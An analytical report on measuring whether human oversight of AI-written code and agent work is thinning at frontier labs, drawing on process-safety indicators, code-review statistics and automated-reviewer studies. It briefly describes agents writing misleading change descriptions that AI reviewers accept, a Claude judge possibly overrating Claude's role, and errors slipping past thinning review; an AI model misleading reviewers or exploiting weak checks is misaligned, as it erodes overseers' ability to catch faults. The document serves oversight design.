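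For 2010, the year of the explosion, Transocean's formula produced a safety payout of 115%. Because of the deaths, a board committee set the injury-rate component to zero, which lowered the payout to 67.4%. The company still described 2010 as its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the dead. The formula could produce such a high payout without anyone falsifying a figure, because it measured what its designers had chosen.

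Nuclear plants, where a bad figure brought extra inspections, provide more direct evidence of distorted reporting. One of NRC's indicators counts events that did or could have disabled a safety system. NRC found that plants reported potential failures less often after the indicator took effect. The plants also reported fewer events than a national laboratory counted in their incident reports. A group of industry reviewers blamed confusing rules, and NRC's staff agreed that people could reasonably interpret them differently. Confusion may well explain part of the gap, but it doesn't easily explain why reporting became less consistent just when the count began to affect inspections.

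Removing a measure from the bonus formula can also lead staff to neglect the work it tracks. The process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery believed that staff completed fewer safety actions because the company had stopped rewarding them for it. A company can avoid some of these problems by having people outside the team recount the figure from original records, as the laboratory did.

### Warnings that led to no action

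On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, the Macondo well had a kick and the crew was slow to respond. *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators*, a presentation of the Chemical Safety Board's preliminary findings, records that BP investigated only the geology, to limit lost drilling time. BP's wells team leader called the crew's response "very poor", but he said this in an interview after the blowout.

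A few months earlier, another Transocean crew, on the Sedco 711 in the North Sea, had also responded late to a kick, and oil and gas reached the rig floor. Nothing ignited, and the crew sealed the well. Transocean wrote an advisory about the incident but did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon's crew or anyone else outside the North Sea.

EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies* reports that the board's investigators believed robust indicators might have revealed many of the companies' management failings before the disaster. That is plausible for weaknesses nobody had noticed. But the companies already had two examples of slow responses to kicks, and a chart of response times would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on it.

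At Davis-Besse, the NRC came close to acting in time. After another plant found dangerous cracks in its tubes, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. By the end of November, operators had found cracks in every other reactor of the same make. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised on a 16 February shutdown.

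NRC's estimate of the risk of letting the reactor run exceeded the level it generally accepts, and GAO and its consultants judged even that estimate too low. NRC had no guidance on how such an estimate should affect a decision to shut a plant, so it applied the rules for amending operating licences, and did not always follow them. GAO recommended that NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, but NRC disagreed.

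### Have leading indicators predicted major accidents?

Nobody seems to have shown that a leading indicator predicts major process accidents. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, examined more than 20 contributions to the debate that Hopkins started. The four-tier pyramid assumes that minor events and major accidents are statistically related, an idea that goes back to the Heinrich triangle. Mazri argues that nobody has ever proved this for process safety, though the paper analyses concepts and contains no statistical test of its own. It cites a 2016 literature review by Swuste and colleagues that found more than 15 definitions of a process safety indicator, which would make it hard to combine results from different companies.

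The rarity of accidents is an even greater obstacle. Suppose again that a regulator watches 500 plants that have ten major accidents a year between them, and that an indicator flags 100 plants that really are three times as dangerous as the rest. Over three years, about 13 of the roughly 30 accidents would happen at flagged plants, compared with about six if the indicator were worthless. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so a regulator with data from every plant could show that the indicator works. A company with only five plants would need about 300 years to collect the same number of accidents.

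Such a test requires comparable figures from many plants, but companies keep most of their early-warning indicators private. Mazri considers HSE's method of pairing two measures for each barrier more promising, because the link between maintaining an alarm and having a working alarm is direct enough to check. He notes, however, that the method ignores how barriers affect one another.

NRC ran something close to a predictive test in 1999, before it adopted its indicators. Using past data, it found that the count of safety system failures identified every plant on its watch list of poor performers, every plant with a declining trend and some that were below average. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test compared the count with NRC's opinion of the plants rather than with their accidents. A high hit rate also means little unless we know how many good plants the count flags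 by mistake. Plants reported potential failures less consistently once the indicator was in use, so its earlier success may not have lasted.

GAO also found that all five plants that reached NRC's highest level of oversight between 2001 and 2005 had open problems with human performance or with finding and fixing faults. GAO counted problems open either before or during that oversight, so some plants may have developed them only after it began. Five plants are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

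Defenders reply that indicators were always meant to prompt inquiry, not to forecast accidents. The nuclear industry told the NRC not to rely on indicators as its main tool for detecting decline, because inspections cover much more. A speaker at a 2012 U.S. Chemical Safety Board hearing similarly said that an indicator is not "the phenomena itself", and recommended using surveys and accident investigations as well.

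The imaginary plants show why this defence is reasonable. A flagged plant has only about a 4% chance of a major accident in a given year, so predicting an accident at every flagged plant would nearly always be wrong. But the flagged plants make up 20% of all plants and would have 43% of the accidents, so the flag would still help inspectors decide which plants to visit first.

In a September 2009 email, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, complained that the company's leading indicators were "all just different incident metrics". He suggested asking rig managers how many jobs had started without a discussion of the hazards. He expected them to answer zero. The useful question would be the next one, "how do you KNOW that?", because they would have to go out on deck to answer it properly.

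However, if an indicator is meant to prompt inquiry, a good reading does not justify less inquiry. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so the plant received fewer inspections and less discussion at regional meetings. The defence that indicators are meant to prompt inquiry therefore fails wherever managers take a green reading to mean that no inquiry is needed.

### Tests for a lab's indicator

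An indicator of human checks at a frontier lab should pass seven tests, which follow from the failures above and from Hopkins's point about frequency. It would be unreasonable to also require that the indicator has already predicted a disaster, since process safety has far more accidents to study and has not met that standard.

1. It concerns a named barrier against a named hazard. A count of outages on a public chatbot, for example, reveals little about whether people would catch a change that weakens the next model's safety training.
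2. It moves when the barrier weakens. A lab can check this by recalculating the figure for a period when it knows that a check was failing. It should also compare each reading with its own past figures, as well as with any fixed limit.
3. The events are common enough for a real change to stand out from chance within weeks or months, before the lab's models and methods change again.
4. A measure of quality accompanies any count of activity. If a lab counts completed reviews, somebody should examine a random sample of them again.
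5. People outside the team can recompute the figure from original records, and nobody's bonus or launch date depends on that figure alone.
6. The reading is sometimes bad. If every team has been green for a year, the lab should re-examine the threshold before it congratulates the teams.
7. A named person must respond to a bad reading by a set deadline and has the authority to stop work. A good reading does not entitle anyone to reduce the checking.

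## What does a rising share of AI-written code show?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published figures on how much of their work AI now does. These figures measure exposure, meaning how much work depends on human checks. A high figure does not show that people are losing control of the work, because a lab with high exposure may check its work well or badly.

### What the labs have counted

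Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026, the share had passed 80%. Anthropic also reports that the amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The typical engineer now produces eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude writes at least 80% of the company's code. If that share holds for the typical engineer, that engineer writes at most 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. This rough estimate suggests that most of the growth is code that no person typed. In 2024, nearly every line had a human author who knew it in detail. For much of today's code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely, if anyone does.

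OpenAI measures how long its agents run instead of how much code they write. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. Agents that run in parallel count separately, and so do subagents, the helpers that an agent launches.

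Agents' running time gives a sense of how thinly people's attention is spread. If everyone in the research organisation spent an hour a day checking agents, they would have had more than 7.5 minutes for each agent-hour before June, and about 2.4 minutes by mid-August. Running time doesn't measure output, though, because an hour in which an agent makes no progress counts as much as an hour it spends repairing a training program.

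The average also obscures large differences between people. OpenAI's median researcher by agent use now consumes more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile consumes more than $7,000. If spending roughly tracks output, the heaviest users have far more work to check than the average suggests, in the same number of hours.

Google says AI writes 75% of its new code. In October 2026 its AI lab, Google DeepMind, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and concluded that people remained involved even where AI automated parts of it.

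The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements place different emphasis on how much AI speeds up research, but neither addresses how well people check the work.

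The 88% figure comes closer to measuring oversight than the others because it concerns what people did. But as worded, it includes both an engineer who redesigned a change and one who nudged the agent once. It also doesn't show whether anyone read the other 12% before the merge.

### What "leads" means

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure that covers research as well as code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and that the company will publish such measures regularly. That figure, for August, is up from below 1% in February, according to IT之家.

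The word "leads" comes from a scale that the research group Epoch AI proposed in June in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI broke AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1. Marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, much as before |
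| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4. Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| 5. Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

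Epoch AI's researchers assigned their own ratings and called them quite subjective. Anthropic had Claude do the rating. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned the ratings.

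A separate judge ensures that no model grades its own findings, but two Claude models may share a tendency to overrate or underrate Claude's part in the work. A constant bias would distort the trend little. Changing the judge could distort it more, because a newer model might rate the same records differently and so change the figure even if Claude's part in the work had stayed the same. Anthropic could test for both problems by asking people to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing the judge's answers.

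Level 4 work includes human approval by definition, so people still check the 26%, but they can approve work they don't understand. One engineer might read the code behind an experiment and question its conclusions, while another approves the same experiment because the summary looks sensible. The task would be at level 4 in both cases, but only the first engineer exercised the informed control that Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight requires.

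Moving from level 3 to level 4 also removes a source of understanding. At level 3, a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces, so she learns how the work fits together by doing it, while at level 4 she has to make a separate effort to learn it. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's work was at level 3 or above, with more than 64% at level 3 and none at level 5. A modest improvement in the models could move much of the level 3 work to level 4 within months.

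A rise at level 5 would be the most direct warning on this scale, since a task can reach that level because people have stopped checking it. But records show only that somebody approved a result, not how carefully they looked, so a judge working from records could keep a task at level 4 indefinitely after the check has become a formality.

A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also objects to such measures because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose AI leads one of a company's 100 tasks. If people hand over 25 more, AI's share rises to 26%. It also rises to 26% if they hand over nothing and start 34 new tasks, all led by AI, because AI then leads 35 of 134 tasks.

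Anthropic says that its staff use Claude for some work that nobody would otherwise have done, so its share of AI-written code has probably risen both because people added tasks and because they handed over existing ones. Both changes make oversight harder, since people have more to check and lose familiarity with work they used to do.

### Why exposure is not decay

As AI writes a larger share of a lab's code, the lab has more to lose from poor oversight, but the share doesn't show whether oversight is working. If every reviewer began approving changes unread tomorrow, the share would be the same the next day. It therefore fails a basic test of an indicator, which is that it should change when oversight weakens. Anthropic's own proposal measures how much research AI performs separately from how well people oversee agents.

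The share isn't even a good measure of exposure, because the same rise can leave reviewers with much more code to read or no more than before. If people write an amount of code *H* and AI writes a fraction *s* of the total, the total is *H*/(1 − *s*). If the AI share rises from 80% to 95% while people write as much as before, the total grows from 5*H* to 20*H*, and reviewers have four times as much to read. But the share would also reach 95% if people wrote only a quarter as much and the total stayed at 5*H*.

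Output per engineer is more useful than the share of code written by AI because we can compare it with the time available for review. Suppose that in 2024 each engineer at a lab merged 400 lines a day and spent an hour a day reviewing 400 lines by colleagues, or nine seconds a line. If output rises eightfold to 3,200 lines and each engineer still reviews for an hour, each line gets just over a second. Reviewing at the original pace would take eight hours a day, leaving no time in the working day to decide what to build or explain it to an agent.

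Review hours could rise, because engineers who no longer type code have more time to read it. If each engineer spent half the day on review, four times as long as before, they would have 4.5 seconds per line, half as much as before.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. But the eightfold rise is in merged code, so Anthropic's checks did not prevent the rise. Unless its engineers now spend eight times as many hours on review, they spend less time on each line than they did in 2024. This means the company checks its code differently, but not necessarily that more faults get through, which the catch rate would measure.

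### Reasons to discount the load

The calculation assumes that eight times as many lines need eight times as much review. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

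If the need for review grew only as fast as productivity, the hour of review would have to become four hours, or two, instead of eight, which is manageable. But low-value code still takes time to read, and a fault in it is as easy to miss as one in valuable code. The poll and the guess are therefore good reasons to doubt that useful work has grown eightfold, but weaker reasons to doubt a large increase in the amount of code to review.

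A stronger reply is that much of the new code carries little risk. Anthropic's staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and to do cleanup they had long put off, and a mistake in a throwaway script may lose someone an afternoon of work. Reviewing such a script as closely as a lab's training code would waste reviewers' time.

Cleanup can still touch important systems. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors (failures in requests between programs) a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Reading all the fixes closely, at half an hour each, would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If most of them followed a few patterns, the engineer could reasonably have read some fixes of each pattern and relied on tests for the rest. The drop in errors is good evidence that the fixes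 worked, but it doesn't rule out other effects.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its risk. The debugging flag that crashed Anthropic's training jobs would add very little to a count of lines of code.

Automated review also adds capacity, and people can safely spend less time on each line to the extent that it catches the problems they would have caught. But Anthropic's automated reviewer is a Claude model, so when a Claude model also wrote the code, the reviewer may overlook the same problems the writer did.

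### A more informative ratio

A lab can take these replies into account by measuring its output per hour of qualified human attention separately for each level of risk. In the invented example below, two teams start from the same position, and both increase their weekly output from 10,000 lines to 80,000 without adding to their 20 hours of review.

| Team | High-risk lines | Hours reviewing them | High-risk lines per hour | Low-risk lines | Hours reviewing them | Low-risk lines per hour |
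|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams in 2024 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 9,000 | 10 | 900 |
| Team A now | 1,500 | 15 | 100 | 78,500 | 5 | 15,700 |
| Team B now | 8,000 | 10 | 800 | 72,000 | 10 | 7,200 |

Both teams now review 4,000 lines an hour, up from 500, and AI may write the same share of the code in each. But Team A reads its high-risk code as slowly as it did in 2024, while Team B reads its own eight times as fast. Team B's managers should find out whether its reviewers still catch faults in that code. At 15,700 lines an hour, Team A is only sampling its low-risk code, which is reasonable as long as the code is in fact low-risk.

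The risk level should depend on how much harm an undetected fault could do, so a one-line change to how a lab scores its next model would rank above a thousand lines of charting code. Anthropic could start with its existing 542 task categories, 378 of which are at the finest level of detail, and rate each for potential harm as well as for automation.

"Qualified" attention means time spent examining the work by someone who knows the system well enough to notice a fault. The hours between a request for review and its approval don't count, because the request may have been waiting in a queue.

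A team under pressure could improve its ratio by relabelling risky code as low-risk. People outside the team should therefore set the categories in advance and reclassify a random sample of changes, including some unread changes that the team marked as low-risk.

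## Can review times, comments and approval rates show that code review is thinning?

Review records can show that reviewers leave fewer signs of attention on each change, but can't by themselves show that reviewers miss more faults. The records are easy to collect because the software that hosts a codebase logs each pull request's reviewers, their comments and decisions, and when they reviewed it. Frontier labs have published few of these figures, so most of the evidence comes from open-source projects and ordinary software companies.

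### Did anyone review the change?

The simplest signal is the share of merged changes that someone other than the author reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured this share in the public code of 224 organisations, of which 179 were AI developers and 45 were larger organisations with some AI projects. It compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. The projects merged about 54,000 changes in the first quarter of 2024 and 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

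To detect AI use, the researchers looked for pull requests from an agent's own account, branch names that begin with an AI tool's prefix, and markers in the code's history such as "Generated with Claude Code". By the second quarter of 2026 they found such traces in 17% of pull requests. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no trace and some projects erase the traces when they merge. They also separated 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. They defined this group by volume alone, so its members may or may not use AI.

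| Who submitted the change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI use detected | No such changes found | 71% | No such changes found | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

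The review rate for changes without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout. The rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting projects by their number of core contributors instead of their number of changes removes that gap. The gap therefore seems to come from some very busy projects rather than from a general habit of accepting AI-written code without review.

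Across all three groups, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 76% to 68%. Nearly all of the decline came from the 42 high-volume accounts. Without them, the share was 77% in both periods, so a lab that tracked only the overall share would wrongly suspect all its reviewers. Even for those accounts, the share fell much less in projects that were active in every period, where people still reviewed 44% of their changes in June 2026.

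*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a much broader decline at a mid-sized software firm, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. Output per developer doubled after ten months. The total number of changes tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

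A low share of changes with a human reviewer can also be a deliberate choice. In *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an OpenAI engineer describes a team that built an internal product of about a million lines without writing any by hand. People on the team may review changes but don't have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing. The share is a poor measure of decay on such a team. It becomes informative if a lab decides in advance which changes need a human reader, as He and colleagues recommend, and then counts how many of those went without one.

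The share also depends on what people record. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. They note that a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a comment. In projects where they could compare the two, people visibly took part in reviewing a similar share of agent-written changes (30%) and human-written ones (31%).

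### What did the reviewers write?

A review can be a single click, so comments give a better idea of how much attention a change received. Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments on particular lines of code became much rarer in the open-source projects. By June 2026, changes without detected AI use received 46% as many of these comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, and changes with detected AI use received 36% of the same baseline. The share of ordinary accounts' changes that people reviewed stayed almost the same, so that measure alone would not have shown the decline.

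Much of the fall comes from larger changes. The study's monthly figures imply that, where the researchers detected no AI use, reviewers wrote about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.10 in June 2026, a drop of a quarter. Meanwhile, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600. If people needed to read the extra lines, it is worrying that reviewers commented less on more code. But the study counted every line, including code that tools generate automatically and nobody would normally read.

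Comments declined whether or not the researchers detected AI use, so the study can't show that AI authorship caused the decline. It can't rule that out either, because the group without detected AI use must contain some AI-written code.

Open-source maintainers often review work by strangers and discuss it in public, whereas colleagues at a lab can settle a question in a meeting or a private message, so a lab could have fewer written comments and better review. But AI writes a far larger share of the code at Anthropic than the researchers could detect in these open-source projects, so the pressure on Anthropic's reviewers may well be greater.

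At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes on which a person wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a reviewer approves without writing anything, stayed at about half of all changes but rose from about 56% to 69% of changes that received any human review. A lab should use the second figure, because including changes that nobody reviewed makes silent approval look less common.

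The median reviewer at the company commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comments per reviewer roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers read as many changes closely as before but barely checked the additional ones. Adding reviewers would probably help in that case.

A drop in comments can also be a good sign, because one comment about a flawed design can be worth more than ten about variable names. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and some interviewees said AI had fixed minor faults before they looked at the code.

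But the same survey supports the pessimistic reading more strongly. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% of developers said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19% said this happens less often. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and people who find review a burden may have been more willing to answer. Even so, the developers were judging how thorough their own reviews were, which comment counts don't measure.

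Some evidence suggests that people examine AI-written code at least as closely as other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He and colleagues, however, found no difference in the number of rounds.

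These comparisons are compatible with a general decline in review, because they compare two kinds of code at the same time and attention to both could fall together. Reviewers may also comment more because the code is harder to follow, or because they are managing the agent that wrote it. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, versus less than 2% on human-written changes.

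### How long did the review take?

Time to approval combines the hours a request spends in a queue with the minutes someone spends reading it. It can therefore rise or fall while review thins, as happened at the company with the doubling target.

He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved edit to the moment the change was merged or closed. The threshold for the slowest tenth of changes rose during 2025 to about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 because more changes received no comments from a person. For changes on which a person had commented, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. A manager who saw only the overall figure could have mistaken its fall for a sign that reviewers had caught up.

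Time per line would be more informative, but ordinary review logs don't record reading time, so it has to be inferred from workload. Each reviewer at the company handled about twice as many changes as before, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Unless reviewers spent more hours reviewing, they had less than half as long for each line.

Timestamps set an upper limit on how long someone could have spent reading a finished change. Suppose a reviewer approves a 600-line change one minute after receiving it. At nine seconds a line, a close reading would take an hour and a half, so she can't have read the finished change closely. She may have followed the work earlier, while the agent was doing it, and a lab should check for that before blaming her. A long delay doesn't show that a change was read carefully, because a reviewer who approves it after two days may have looked at it for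 only ten seconds.

A lab could therefore count the changes that people approve faster than they could read them. The time threshold should depend on the type of change. Lopopolo's team has agents that regularly tidy up the code, and its engineers can review most of these changes in under a minute. That may be enough for a mechanical edit, but not for a change to how a lab scores its next model.

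Reviewers may also feel pushed to approve quickly. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% felt it less often. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". If managers reward short approval times, they increase this pressure and make approval time a less useful measure.

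### What the acceptance rate hides

The acceptance rate, the share of proposed changes that reviewers approve, seems to reflect the quality of review more directly. It should rise if reviewers stop checking the code, because they will reject fewer changes, but it also rises when the code improves.

Let *f* be the share of changes that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of sound changes that reviewers reject by mistake. Reviewers then accept (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) + *f*(1 − *c*) of all changes. The second term, *f*(1 − *c*), is the share of all changes that are escaped defects, meaning faulty changes that pass review. In the hypothetical example below, a team receives 1,000 changes and *r* is always 2%.

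| Case | Faulty changes | Catch rate | Faults caught | Sound changes refused | Acceptance rate | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80% | 80 | 18 | 90% | 20 (2%) |
| Code improves | 40 | 80% | 32 | 19 | 95% | 8 (0.8%) |
| Review weakens | 100 | 32% | 32 | 18 | 95% | 68 (6.8%) |
| Code gets worse and review weakens | 200 | 41% | 82 | 16 | 90% | 118 (11.8%) |

Acceptance can rise from 90% to 95% either because the share of faulty changes falls from 10% to 4% or because reviewers catch 32% of them instead of 80%. More than eight times as many faulty changes get through in the second case. If the code gets worse as review weakens, acceptance can stay at 90% while almost six times as many faulty changes get through as before.

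To distinguish better code from weaker review, a lab can re-examine a random sample of the changes that reviewers approved. Someone who checked 100 of these and found every fault would expect about one fault if the code had improved and about seven if review had weakened. The refused changes don't reveal the difference, because in both cases the team refuses about 50 changes, 32 of which contain real faults. A lab can also plant faults to measure the catch rate directly.

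Acceptance rates can fall while human review thins. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of submitted changes that were eventually merged drifted down from 91% to 85% as review thinned, so a manager watching for a suspicious rise in approvals would have had no warning.

### Do more faults get through?

Reversions, in which engineers undo a change after merging it, are a lagging indicator of faults that review missed. They are the best evidence against alarm about thinner human review. At the company that doubled its output, reversions fell slightly as a share of all changes. Developers who adopted AI had no larger a share of their changes reverted. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature.

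This is good evidence that quality did not collapse. Suppose engineers notice and revert a quarter of the defects that get past review. In the acceptance example, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 32% would then raise the share of changes reverted from 0.5% to 1.7%, which a company with thousands of changes a month would notice. A decline that large could have stayed hidden only if the code had improved at the same time, or if people had also become worse at noticing faults after the merge.

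One explanation is that automated review made up for the human review the company lost. Another is that the lost reviews had caught few serious faults. He and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, and they warn that many defects, some incidents and most maintenance problems don't show up as reversions.

The number of reversions can also rise while their share of all changes falls. By April 2026, the company's developers were each submitting about 1.8 times as many changes and about 1.4 times as many reversions because of AI, by the study's estimate. The total matters more than the share for a frontier lab if a single bad change to its training code could do serious harm.

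Reversions also depend on somebody noticing the fault, so the flat reversion rate at a software company is weaker evidence about a lab's training code than about the lab's website.

In 2014 McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, in *The impact of code review coverage and code review participation on software quality*. Bodkin and colleagues cite the study's finding that participation in reviews predicted software quality, measured by defects after release. That gives a lab some reason to track participation as well as the share of changes reviewed.

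The finding comes from a time when people wrote the code and automated reviewers were far weaker. It is also a correlation, so teams that discussed their changes more may have been more careful in other ways. If automated reviewers now catch many of the faults that people used to find, human participation could fall by half with little effect on visible defects. The results at He and colleagues' company fit that possibility, so it is important to know how good automated reviewers are.

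### When AI also does the reviewing

Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, but these were all bugs that the existing checks had missed. A lab that wants to replace its human reviewers needs to know how often the tool catches what they would have caught. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide an estimate in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*

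The test used 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one company's private code, each with a bug that people had confirmed. AI reviewers examined each change without being told that it contained a bug, and succeeded if one of their five most important comments described it. On the open-source changes, the best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, up from a best score of 47.7% five months earlier. This reviewer found about 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and 64% of those that people discovered only afterwards.

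These rates strongly support adding an automated reviewer, but they give weaker support for removing the human reviewers. Suppose that people catch 80 of every 100 faults. A tool with these rates would find about 13 of the 20 they missed, so people and the tool together would catch about 93. If the tool replaced the people, it would find the same 13 and about 64 of the 80 that people catch, for a total of 77. About 23 faults would then escape, compared with 20 with people alone and 7 with both.

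The gap could be larger at a lab. The AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the rest of the project to recognise. Some AI reviewers also accepted misleading descriptions of a change, which is a particular problem when an agent writes both the change and its description.

Another limit is that an automated reviewer may make no comment on faulty code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own tool reviews every pull request inside the company. The team deliberately tuned it to avoid false alarms, even though it would miss some real faults, because engineers ignore a noisy tool. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. The lack of comments on the other 64% doesn't establish that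 they were sound, and the team warns colleagues against treating a clean review as a guarantee. Encouragingly, the team also saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, though it gave no figures.

Automated reviewers also make human review harder to measure. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an automated reviewer. The tool added a useful check, but the increase doesn't show whether people read the code more closely. At He and colleagues' company, automated accounts wrote about half of all review comments, so including those comments in the count would have hidden the thinning of human review.

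Removing automated accounts from the count no longer removes all AI-written comments, because people also post them under their own names. Among developers in Newman and colleagues' survey who described how they use AI for review, 23% had it generate comments and post them automatically without edits. The open-source study would probably count such comments as human, so human commentary in its sample may have fallen further than it reports.

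AI-written reviews can also change what people look for. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received such reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. A lab that counted comments would have recorded an improvement. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't, perhaps because the people with the most to review are the most likely to seek help.

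A lab can limit these distortions by recording, along with the account that posted each comment, whether a person wrote it, a person checked or edited it, or nobody read it before it was posted. For approvals, it could record whether the reviewer opened the changed files or only the automated summary. Opening a file is weak evidence of reading it, but an approval from someone who opened none of the changed files should not count as human review.

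## What does it mean when interventions and escalations fall?

A falling count of interventions can mean that agents make fewer errors, that people notice fewer of them, or that people are less willing to act on the errors they notice. Code review mostly happens after an agent has finished, but an intervention happens during the work, so a person who notices an error must also decide whether correcting it is worth interrupting the agent.

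In the invented example below, a team's agents take 10,000 actions a week. The number of interventions halves in every later case.

| Case | Errors | Errors people notice | Interventions | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Agents make fewer errors | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| People pay less attention | 100 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| People are less willing to act | 100 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
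| Agents make fewer but subtler errors | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

The last case may be the most realistic for improving models, because they probably stop making obvious errors first. In that case, the agents are better than before, but more errors go uncaught because the remaining ones are harder to see.

Unwillingness to intervene is easy to overlook because logs don't record when someone considered stopping an agent but let it run. Stopping an agent can lose hours of computing, and larger interventions lose far more. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models.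 A lab will probably accept a restriction more readily if it can use the freed computing elsewhere.

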